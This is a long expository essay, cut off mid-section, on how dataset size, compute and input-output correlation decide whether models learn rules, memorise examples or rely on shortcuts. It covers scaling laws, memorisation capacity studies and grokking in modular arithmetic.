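# How dataset size, compute and input-output correlation affect whether a model learns reliable patterns or memorises spurious ones

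## What a model can take from its training data

Machine learning produces a program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of having a programmer write the rules by hand. Training gradually adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, so that its outputs match the examples more closely. The goal is to get right answers on new cases, which depends on what the model learned from the examples. It may have learned a pattern that holds elsewhere, memorised individual examples, or come to rely on a coincidence in the data. The amount of data, the computation spent on training and the strength of the link between inputs and outputs all affect what it learns.

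A language model learns from text by predicting it. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. This stage, called pretraining, does not check whether sentences are true. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people.

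### Four things behind an answer

A language model may well correctly complete the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that the model may have stored Lindgren's country of birth, or it may assign Sweden to anyone with a Swedish-sounding name.

A model's answer to any kind of question can come from a reliable rule, a stored fact, a shortcut or a guess. A reliable rule is a pattern that also holds for new cases, such as the procedure for adding two numbers. A model generalises when it answers new cases correctly because it has learned such a rule. A stored fact concerns one particular thing, such as one politician's date of birth, and doesn't help with anyone else's; storing such facts is memorisation. A shortcut relies on a spurious correlation instead of the evidence that would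 settle the answer. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the output that holds in the training data but isn't a reliable basis for the answer. A guess isn't based on anything that bears on the particular question, although the model will usually have learned what sort of answer fits, and so gives a date when someone asks for a birthday.

Saynova and colleagues sort completions by origin, though their scheme has a category for ordinary running text in place of the reliable rule in the list above. They treat an answer as a guess unless it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the question. To collect clean cases of shortcuts, they made up people's names, since no model can have memorised anything about a person who does not exist. They also re-examined 1,209 prompts that the older language model GPT-2 XL completes correctly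 and that earlier researchers had used to find where the model stores facts. In 510 of them the model probably relied on surface cues such as the form of a name, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that it had probably not memorised them, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model has stored the fact.

Wrong answers also have mixed origins. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model gives as if it were fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and none gave the correct answer, the Production Guild of Great Britain. The word "hallucination" describes the output whatever its cause, so it covers both wrong guesses and errors from applying a shortcut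 to an exception. The two look alike to a reader, but a guess tends to change when the question is reworded, while a shortcut can produce the same wrong answer every time.

Learning a shortcut differs from memorising examples, because a shortcut is a generalisation, though one that fails when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, which it could not have done by only storing the training pictures. When position no longer indicated the answer, it did no better than chance, because it had learned positions and ignored shapes. The paper also describes a real classifier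 that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

Memorisation and shortcuts show up in different tests. A model that has only memorised its training data fails on new examples of the same kind, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut passes that test but fails when the data change and the spurious link no longer holds. Training on more examples of the same kind can help with memorisation, but those examples contain the same spurious link. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

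Models take shortcuts partly because of how training works. A pattern shared by many examples repeatedly pushes the parameters in the same direction, while an isolated fact does so only when its own example comes up. Models therefore tend to learn shared patterns faster, as the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains. This usually favours reliable rules, but it can also favour unreliable ones, such as guessing a person's birthplace from their surname, because many examples share that correlation too. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) adds that the shortest rule that fits all the training data may rest on a peculiarity of those data, which cannot be detected from the training examples alone.

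Memorisation is sometimes useful. The same essay gives the example of the penguin, which is so unlike other birds that a model may do best to memorise it as an exception without changing the general pattern.

### Data, compute and correlation

Dataset size can mean the number of tokens a model processes in training, the number of distinct examples among them, or the number of times a given fact appears (its exposures). In four passes (epochs) over a billion tokens, a model processes four billion tokens, but the number of distinct examples doesn't change, and a fact that occurs once in the text gets four exposures. Four billion tokens of fresh text take the same computation, but might mention that fact forty times or never. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), describes removing duplicate passages as standard practice, because it improves generalisation and reduces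 word-for-word memorisation.

Compute is the arithmetic spent on training. For ordinary language models a simple approximation serves:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. The factor of six comes from the operations each parameter takes part in per token: about two when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training procedure calculates the correction. A developer whose compute doubles can train a model twice as large, process twice as much new text, or go through the old text a second time. The formula gives the same compute for all three options, but it doesn't measure what the model learns from each.

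*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) used more than 400 training runs to study how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. It found that both should grow in about equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Its model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and processed 1.4 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³, operations. The earlier model Gopher used the same compute on four times the parameters and a quarter of the tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 is best only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model takes less compute to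 run.

Correlation between input and output needs a measure that works for names and cities as well as for numbers. Information theory starts from entropy, the average surprise in an outcome Y:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has three. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows the input X. The difference between them is the mutual information:

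I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides the mutual information between input and output by the output's entropy, H(Y), to get the share of uncertainty about the output that the input can resolve. It proves that no model, whatever its size, can exceed that share. A richer input, such as a document that contains the answer, can raise the limit.

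### A capital, a birthday and a birthplace

Suppose a quiz asks for the capitals of 64 countries. Each country comes up equally often and has a different capital. The quiz also asks for people's birthdays, which are spread evenly over 365 days, and their birthplaces, which are split evenly among four cities. The input for the questions about people is their surname. Surnames are unrelated to birthdays, but each of the four equally common surnames is linked to a different city. Of the people with a given surname, 70% were born in the linked city and 10% in each of the other three.

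| Question | Input | Uncertainty without the input (bits) | Uncertainty with the input (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Best answer from the input alone is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Country | 6.00 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 100% |
| Birthday | Surname | 8.51 | 8.51 | 0.00 | 0.3% |
| Birthplace | Surname | 2.00 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 70% |

Birthplace is the case that can mislead a model. Knowing the surname removes about a third of the uncertainty and raises accuracy from 25% to 70%, so training will reward a model for using it. But a surname doesn't guarantee a birthplace, and the model will consistently be wrong about people born somewhere other than where their surname suggests. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) controls this kind of link with a single number ρ, the probability that the surname fixes the attribute. With four cities, ρ = 0.6 gives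 the percentages used here.

The figures depend on what counts as the input. A person's full identity determines their birthday, so a model can store the birthdays in its training data, but this does not help with people who are not in that data. High mutual information also does not mean that there is a rule to find. A country completely determines its capital, yet nobody can work out the 64th capital from the other 63. The sum of two numbers is also completely determined by those numbers, but it follows a rule.

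Mutual information also doesn't measure how much computation is needed to use it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short secret seed into a long string of digits. The seed determines every digit, but the string looks random to any observer with realistic computing power and no seed. The paper therefore distinguishes between the structure that a learner with limited compute can extract and the part that stays unpredictable to it, so what counts as a pattern depends partly on compute.

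### What the average loss measures

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula, a scaling law, to the final losses of their models:

L(N,D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token. L₀ is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because some details of text, such as an unknown person's birthday, can't be predicted. Majumdar identifies L₀ with the conditional entropy H(Y|X). The term A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The term B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps, and it shrinks with more tokens. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from training runs. More tokens don't shrink the parameter term, so a small model's loss levels off above what a large enough model can reach. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and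 colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that a small model can't learn some of what a large one learns, even with unlimited data.

The original estimates of the constants were off, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and obtained

L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

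For Chinchilla this comes to 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 (the terms shown are rounded), with the loss in natural logarithms. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens would reduce the loss by less than 0.02.

The law describes existing training runs better than it predicts new ones. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found it accurate in the middle of the range tested but wrong by several percent where model size and the amount of data were badly out of balance, because the law ignores the interaction between them. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and found other constants that fit each set at least as well as the standard ones. When these fits were extrapolated to larger models, their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

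We could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what it had learned, because rules, stored facts and shortcuts all lower the loss. In the birthplace quiz, suppose one model uses only the surname link, giving 70% to the linked city and 10% to each of the others. A second model has stored the birthplaces of 32% of the people in its training data and spreads its probability evenly over the four cities for everybody else. On the training data, both have an average loss of 1.36 bits, although the surname model is right 70% of the time and the memorising model about 49%. On new people from the same population, the surname model's loss stays at 1.36 bits, while the memorising model's rises to 2 bits, the same as a blind guess. On new people whose surnames have no link to any city, the surname model does worse than a blind guess, at 2.62 bits, because it still gives 70% to a city that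 is usually wrong.

Averaging also hides rare errors. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for a model of Gopher's proportions, only 0.02 above Chinchilla's, yet the two models' MMLU scores were more than seven points apart. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a wide class of language models that always output their most probable token. If such a model copies arbitrarily long stretches of some sequence correctly and with near certainty, there are other long sequences that it copies wrongly with almost no increase in average loss. In the paper's test case, the model copies a long row of zeros correctly, but when the row ends in a one, it writes another zero. A single wrong token among so many barely changes the average.

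Perfect accuracy on examples like the training data isn't enough to tell which rule a model has learned. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), 79 models learned to turn statements into yes/no questions, and all reached a perfect score on sentences like those in their training data. Those sentences fitted two rules equally well: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for a sentence such as "The child who can swim has left", where the first auxiliary is "can" but the correct one to move is "has". On such sentences, some models followed the first rule and the others followed the second.

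## Random strings and real text: how much a model can store

A network can memorise a training set even when its labels are unrelated to its inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomised the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An image classifier with 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures. On new pictures it scored 9.78%, about what guessing gives, compared with about 86% after training on the true labels. Random labels made training only slightly slower. On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in a thousand classes, another network fitted 95.2% of the random labels even though its training settings had not been retuned for them.

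This showed that such networks can memorise their training data, but not how much they can store. A random choice among ten classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 randomised training labels of CIFAR-10 carry about 166,000 bits. The network memorised these easily, at a tenth of a bit per parameter. Finding the limit means adding data until the network can no longer memorise all of it.

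### Counting memorised bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues did this for language models in *How much can language models memorize?* (first posted in 2025, published in 2026). They trained hundreds of transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters each.

Their method uses the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives a text x the probability p(x) can encode it in −log₂ p(x) bits, so better predictions mean a shorter code. A short code doesn't prove that the model has memorised the text, since anyone who knows the days of the week can continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". The method therefore needs a reference model, which knows the general patterns but not the particular training set. Morris and colleagues call the information a model holds about its particular dataset unintended memorisation, and the information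 it holds about the process that produced the data generalisation. In practice, the unintended memorisation of a text is the number of bits by which the trained model beats the reference:

m(x) = max(0, log₂ p(x) − log₂ q(x))

Here q(x) is the probability that the reference model gives to the text. Without any knowledge of language, a text of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 704 bits to encode, or 11 bits per token. If encoding it takes 200 bits with the reference model and 170 with the trained model, the 30-bit difference is unintended memorisation. The other 504 bits that the trained model saves are generalisation, because the reference model saves them too.

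If the reference misses patterns that the trained model has learned, the formula counts knowledge of those patterns as memory. Uniformly random strings avoid this problem because there is no rule to learn and no string holds information about any other. When each of the 64 tokens is picked independently, with equal chances for all 2,048 possible tokens, the ideal reference is known exactly, because no predictor that hasn't seen the string can average fewer than 704 bits. Any bits the trained model saves must therefore come from having stored that string.

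To measure capacity, the researchers trained models on larger and larger sets of random strings. The total number of memorised bits grew with the data, then levelled off at the model's capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. By this measure, a model with a million parameters can hold 3.6 million bits, or 450 kilobytes. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 bits (bf16) to 32 bits (fp32) raised capacity by only 9% on average, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

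### Other estimates of capacity

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) got a similar figure in a replication, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, but found that it depends on how long training lasts. They trained all the parameters of a 2.2-million-parameter model on random strings. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and the last doubling of the training time still added a few percent. They also tested LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. The amount also depended on where the adapter was attached. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one attached to the layers that process each token separately stored about 50% more than the one attached to the attention layers, which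 combine information across tokens.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used the same approach on small transformers that had to memorise one random label for each short input, and got only 0.785 bits per parameter. The task, network design and training procedure all differed from those of Morris and colleagues, so it's hard to say which explains the gap. The number of passes through the data needed to memorise random labels grew exponentially with the share of capacity that the labels would fill. Their fitted curve gives about 15 passes for 2% of capacity and about 3,100 for half of it, so a model close to its limit may fail to memorise all the labels because it wasn't trained for long enough.

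A more radical challenge comes from Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They argue that earlier studies trained for too short a time and tuned their training settings too little. In their experiments a model had to learn random facts, such as which object goes with a given subject and relation, until it got every single one right, with up to 40,000 exposures per fact. They then looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could do it, where width means the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The number of facts rose about a thousandfold, from 45 to 49,920, but the necessary width rose only from about 3 to 19. The best fit was

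d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

with d for the width and N for the number of facts. Capacity therefore grows exponentially with width, which sounds incompatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter.

The two agree once we count all the parameters. Each subject and object has its own token, and the model stores a row of d numbers for each token in a table. With 49,920 facts, this table makes up 99% of the parameters, and it grows in proportion to the number of facts. If we don't count the table, the largest model stores about 150 bits per parameter. Counting it, Basareh and colleagues get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits for all datasets of 1,560 facts or more, and the figure seems to be levelling off. For the smallest datasets it was as low as 0.72.

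| Study | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues, 1,560 facts or more | Random facts, all recalled correctly | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels for short inputs | 0.785 |

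I don't expect one constant to cover all of these. I read 3.6 bits per parameter as what small GPT-style models reach on random strings after long training. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates two bits per parameter for factual knowledge.

Basareh and colleagues also tested structured facts. In one dataset, every relation was symmetric: if A was B's sibling, B was also A's. In another, a third of the facts each followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". From 360 facts upwards, these datasets fitted into narrower models than random facts did, because the models used the regularities. This happened only with thorough tuning. When the researchers tuned just the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies had done, structured facts needed the same width as random ones. Whether a model uses a pattern to save space can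 therefore depend on the details of its training, even when the data and architecture stay the same.

### When real text outgrows the model

Real text has patterns, so a model can lower its loss without storing individual passages. Morris and colleagues trained models on text datasets of increasing size. Unintended memorisation grew with the dataset until the data exceeded a model's capacity, then fell, and the model began to generalise.

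The loss on new text followed a double descent curve, falling at first, then rising to a peak, then falling again. The peak appeared around the point where the information in the dataset began to exceed the model's capacity. A plausible explanation is that just below this point, the model can still fit every example, but only by using nearly all its parameters on details that don't help with new text. With more data, it can no longer store everything, so it lowers the loss most by learning what many examples have in common.

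Large language models are far beyond this point. If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Developers have trained models of this size on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes, almost 2,000 times as much. That figure is for tightly compressed text, since it works out to less than four bits per token, and plain text would take several times more space. Compressed size is the fairer comparison because a model doesn't need to store what it can predict. The scaling law in the previous section gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97 in natural logarithms, or 2.8 bits per token. At that rate, the part of 15 trillion tokens that a good model can't predict comes to about 5 terabytes. The 8-billion-parameter model would have room for an average of only 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorised more than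 a tiny part of its training data.

It is less clear that a model generalises because its memory is full. Song and Ye found that small transformers generalised immediately on an arithmetic task, although their estimated capacity was well above what they needed to memorise the training examples. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, followed small transformers as they learned an artificial language. Each sentence had a core of five words, one from each of five categories in a fixed order, and a sixth word from another category before or after the core. Each category had ten words, which gave 100,000 possible cores, and the models trained on half of them. A model that knew the grammar perfectly, but not which cores had appeared in training, could encode a sentence in 14.5 fewer bits than random guessing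 would need. Any further saving on the training sentences must come from remembering them.

At first all three models improved equally on familiar and unfamiliar sentences, so they were learning the grammar. The smallest model stayed close to the 14.5-bit mark for all million training steps. The two larger ones later began to do better on the sentences they had seen than on the others, where their performance got worse. This effect was strongest in the largest model. Capacity helps to explain the difference. Recording which half of the 100,000 cores occurred takes about 100,000 bits. The smallest model had about 1,900 parameters, enough to store some 7,000 bits at the usual rate, while the largest had about 200,000 parameters, which was more than enough for the full record.

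The three researchers present this as evidence against the idea that models memorise first and generalise later. But Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas the artificial-language study followed individual models over time. A model can learn the grammar early in training and still end up memorising if its dataset is small enough and training lasts long enough. The artificial-language results do rule out a simple reading of the 2025 work, that every model has to fill its memory before it can learn a rule.

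### Repeated passages

A model with an average capacity of 0.002 bits per token can still reproduce some passages word for word, because models don't spread their capacity evenly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested for such reproduction in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, using GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on 825 gigabytes of text. They gave a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and called the passage extractable if the model's most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly.

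A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. To check that larger models weren't simply better at predicting text, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size completed only 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases. These shares don't describe ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately included many passages that occurred hundreds of times in the training data. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but the share rose steadily with each doubling of the number of copies. The largest model also completed more passages when given longer prompts, 33% after 50 tokens and 65% after 450, so a test with short prompts misses much of what a model has memorised.

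Passages that occur often on the web may also be easier to learn, for instance because they are boilerplate, so Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, assigned the number of copies at random. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data up to 256 times each, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on how frequent a text was relative to the whole training set. When a text appeared once, models trained on the smaller set memorised it better than models trained on the larger set. Adding other data can therefore reduce memorisation of a passage without removing it. Models could also forget inserted texts that appeared only early in training.

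Removing duplicates reduces memorisation more directly. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates from language models' input text, cites experiments by Lee and colleagues in which deleting repeated passages from the training data cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. It also cites work by Shilov and colleagues in which near-duplicates contributed about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies, so a filter that catches only exact copies leaves much of the memorisation in place.

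Developers can also change what the model learns from each passage. *Apertus* (2025), a report on open language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, describes training with the "Goldfish loss", which leaves selected tokens out of the loss calculation so that the model is never trained to predict a whole passage without gaps. Neither model reproduced inserted book passages, even after 128 exposures. This shows that large models don't inevitably memorise repeated text verbatim, although a test of exact wording doesn't measure whether a model has retained the content.

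Repetition can also harm the rest of what the model learns. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied only how many documents shared that 10%. Repeating a large set a few times did little harm, and repeating a tiny set thousands of times usually did less harm than repeating a medium-sized set a moderate number of times. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 repetitions of 4.5 million tokens. The loss on new text rose by only a few percent, but the model did no better than one trained without repetition using two thirds of the compute.

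Chudnovsky and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off between memorisation and generalisation, and reproduce it in a simple linear model. The peak resembles double descent, but it occurs when the repeated text would fill only a small part of the model's capacity, so memorisation can evidently hurt performance long before a model is full. Even at a generous 20 bits per token, 4.5 million tokens hold 90 million bits, while the capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter would be about 1.2 billion bits.

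### Small models that extrapolate

If large models have room to memorise, small ones might have to learn rules instead. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) tested this with additions and subtractions of the numbers 0 to 9. They held back the four problems that combine 5 and 7 (5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5) and trained four transformers on the other 196. The smallest, with 1,460 parameters, solved the held-back problems in all 40 attempts. The others, with about 5,000, 20,000 and 10.6 million parameters, solved all the training problems but failed the held-back ones every time. But when the models had to learn fifty capital cities, the smallest recalled only 8% of them, while the others recalled them all.

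Barron and White's smallest model probably had room to memorise the whole table but extracted rules instead, much like the small transformers of Song and Ye. Each answer is one of 19 numbers, so the 196 answers contain at most 833 bits. The model could store over 5,000 bits at 3.6 bits per parameter, and about 1,050 even at the 0.72 bits per parameter that Basareh and colleagues measured for their smallest datasets. These figures don't support Barron and White's conclusion that a small model extracts rules because it lacks the space to memorise.

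The smallest model also learned something narrower than a rule for arithmetic. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding problems that could have appeared in its training data, it got none of the additions right and under 5% of the subtractions. Its success was measured on four closely related problems, at the point in training where it scored best. The largest model is a poor comparison because its learning rate was a thousand times lower than the others', but the two middle models had the same settings as the smallest and also failed.

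When Barron and White trained the models on arithmetic and capitals together, none of them solved the held-back problems. The smallest now got fewer than 40% of the arithmetic problems right and 2% of the capitals. The two largest learned all the capitals and all the arithmetic they had seen. In another run, the largest model trained for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000 and still didn't solve 5+7.

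## Modular arithmetic: from a memorised table to a rule

Unlike Barron and White's largest model, some networks that start by memorising arithmetic problems eventually learn the rule if they see enough of the problems and train for long enough.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an arithmetic operation and tested them on the rest. One operation was a + b mod 97, the remainder when a + b is divided by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. With a and b running from 0 to 96, the table has 9,409 entries. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the transformers had to learn from the equations how the numbers relate to each other.

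Their main example was division mod 97, with half the table used for training. A two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters answered nearly all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps (parameter updates). On the other half of the table, it made almost no progress until about step 100,000, when its loss stopped rising and began to fall. It needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of those problems right. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Power and colleagues named this late generalisation grokking.

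The delay grew quickly as the training share shrank. For another operation, which combines two rearrangements of five objects, the researchers trained networks on 25–30% of the table. Here, each 1% cut in the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training problems stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Extra compute could therefore make up for missing data within limits, but the networks did not learn x³ + xy² + y mod 97 in the 100,000 steps allowed, even from 95% of the table.

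Operations tended to need less data when the order of the numbers didn't matter. A network that treats a + b and b + a alike gets two answers from one example. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) therefore counts a problem as covered if either version is in the training set. A random 30% of the addition table covers about 51% of the problems, because the chance that both versions are missing is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. In its experiments, this coverage reflected the useful information in the data better than the number of examples did.

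### Why the rule replaces the table

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies addition mod 113 in one-layer transformers. It distinguishes two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can both answer the training problems: one memorises them, and the other carries out a rule that Nanda and colleagues had found by analysing the internals of such a network.

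The rule places the 113 numbers evenly around a circle and turns addition into rotation. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of their angles, combines these to get the angle for a + b, and gives every possible answer c the score

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over a few whole numbers k, which differ between networks. Every cosine equals 1 for the right answer, but at least some are usually much lower for a wrong one. When the two inputs add up to more than 113, the total wraps past the circle's starting point, which gives the remainder.

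Training minimises the sum of two terms:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters, and α sets the strength of this penalty, called weight decay. Even when the network gets every training answer right, it can lower its prediction loss by raising the scores of the right answers, which makes it more confident. But higher scores require larger parameters, which increase the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small parameters.

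The memorising circuit forms first, so training accuracy is soon perfect while test accuracy is poor. The rule develops more slowly. Once it has formed, the network can make equally confident predictions with smaller parameters by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorised answers, so the total loss keeps falling. Test accuracy rises when the rule's scores outweigh the memorising circuit's scores on new problems. In one run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, the test loss began to fall around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

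Varma and colleagues also built a simple simulation with two ready-made circuits and let training adjust their strengths. It reproduced grokking when the rule was more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn. When they made the rule less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both circuits developed at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

### The critical dataset size

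Each new example adds to what the memorising circuit has to store, but the rule already gives the right answer for it. Suppose that, at a given level of confidence, memorising adds 0.02 to the sum of squared parameters for each example, while the rule requires a sum of 24 regardless of the number of examples. (These numbers are invented, and the sum for memorising need not grow linearly in a real model.) The two sums are equal at 24 / 0.02 = 1,200 examples, which is the critical dataset size.

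| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the rule | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 24 | Memorising |
| 1,200 | 24 | 24 | Neither |
| 3,000 | 60 | 24 | The rule |

Doubling α doubles the penalty on both solutions, so the critical size stays the same.

To test the assumption about parameter size, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which could only be memorised, and others on so much of the real table that they relied almost entirely on the rule. To produce the same scores, the memorising networks needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, and the others did not.

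The theory also predicts that a network should lose a rule it has already learned if its dataset shrinks below the critical size. The researchers trained networks on the full table of 12,769 problems until they answered every problem correctly, then continued training on random subsets of 390 to 1,494 of those problems. The networks therefore saw no new or conflicting examples. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell to almost zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. The drop was sharp and came at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay.

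Near the critical dataset size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 problems, at least six finished with partial test accuracy. Many others had middling test accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. The threshold also depended on whether a network had already learned the rule. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 problems, while networks that already knew the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept.

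### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues had switched it off in their main example. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) also reports perfect test accuracy without it, using a simpler network trained on 80% of an addition table. Varma and colleagues suggest that the training procedure itself may favour efficient circuits, with weight decay adding to the effect. In Power and colleagues' experiments, weight decay did help, more than halving the data needed compared with most other changes to training.

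Hwang and Park think that the symmetries of a task lead the network to the rule. They measured how far a network's predictions violated identities such as a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). Networks first memorised the training data, then generalised as their predictions came to satisfy these identities. The same happened when networks predicted distances in a graph or compared people's ages and heights. This correlation is weak evidence that symmetry causes generalisation, since a network that answers every addition correctly can't violate the identities much. Hwang and Park also penalised violations directly, which made networks generalise up to a hundred times sooner. This shows that symmetry can guide learning, but the penalty supplies part of the rule, and ordinary training does not.

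The length of the delay also depends on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. Varma and colleagues explain that the networks in the non-arithmetic cases started with very large parameters, which let them memorise quickly but took a long time to shrink. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve mathematically and finds that four factors jointly determine whether grokking occurs: the starting parameters, the strength of the real pattern, regularisation (penalties such as weight decay) and the number of examples per input dimension.

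Song and Ye treat grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long transformers took to generalise from half a division table, and how long they took to memorise the same amount of random data. Small models generalised without a delay because they found the rule faster than they could memorise. Larger models memorised much faster, and a consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where the two times were equal. For the larger tables mod 197 and mod 199, no model size gave a delay in all ten runs. Image generators show the opposite order, producing new pictures early in training and copies later.

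### Combining two facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer could learn to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. For example, "Ana's boss is Ben" and "Ben lives in Lima" together imply that Ana's boss lives in Lima. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, or 40,000 facts in all. They trained the model on all these facts and on some of the conclusions that followed from 95% of them, then tested it on other conclusions from the same facts.

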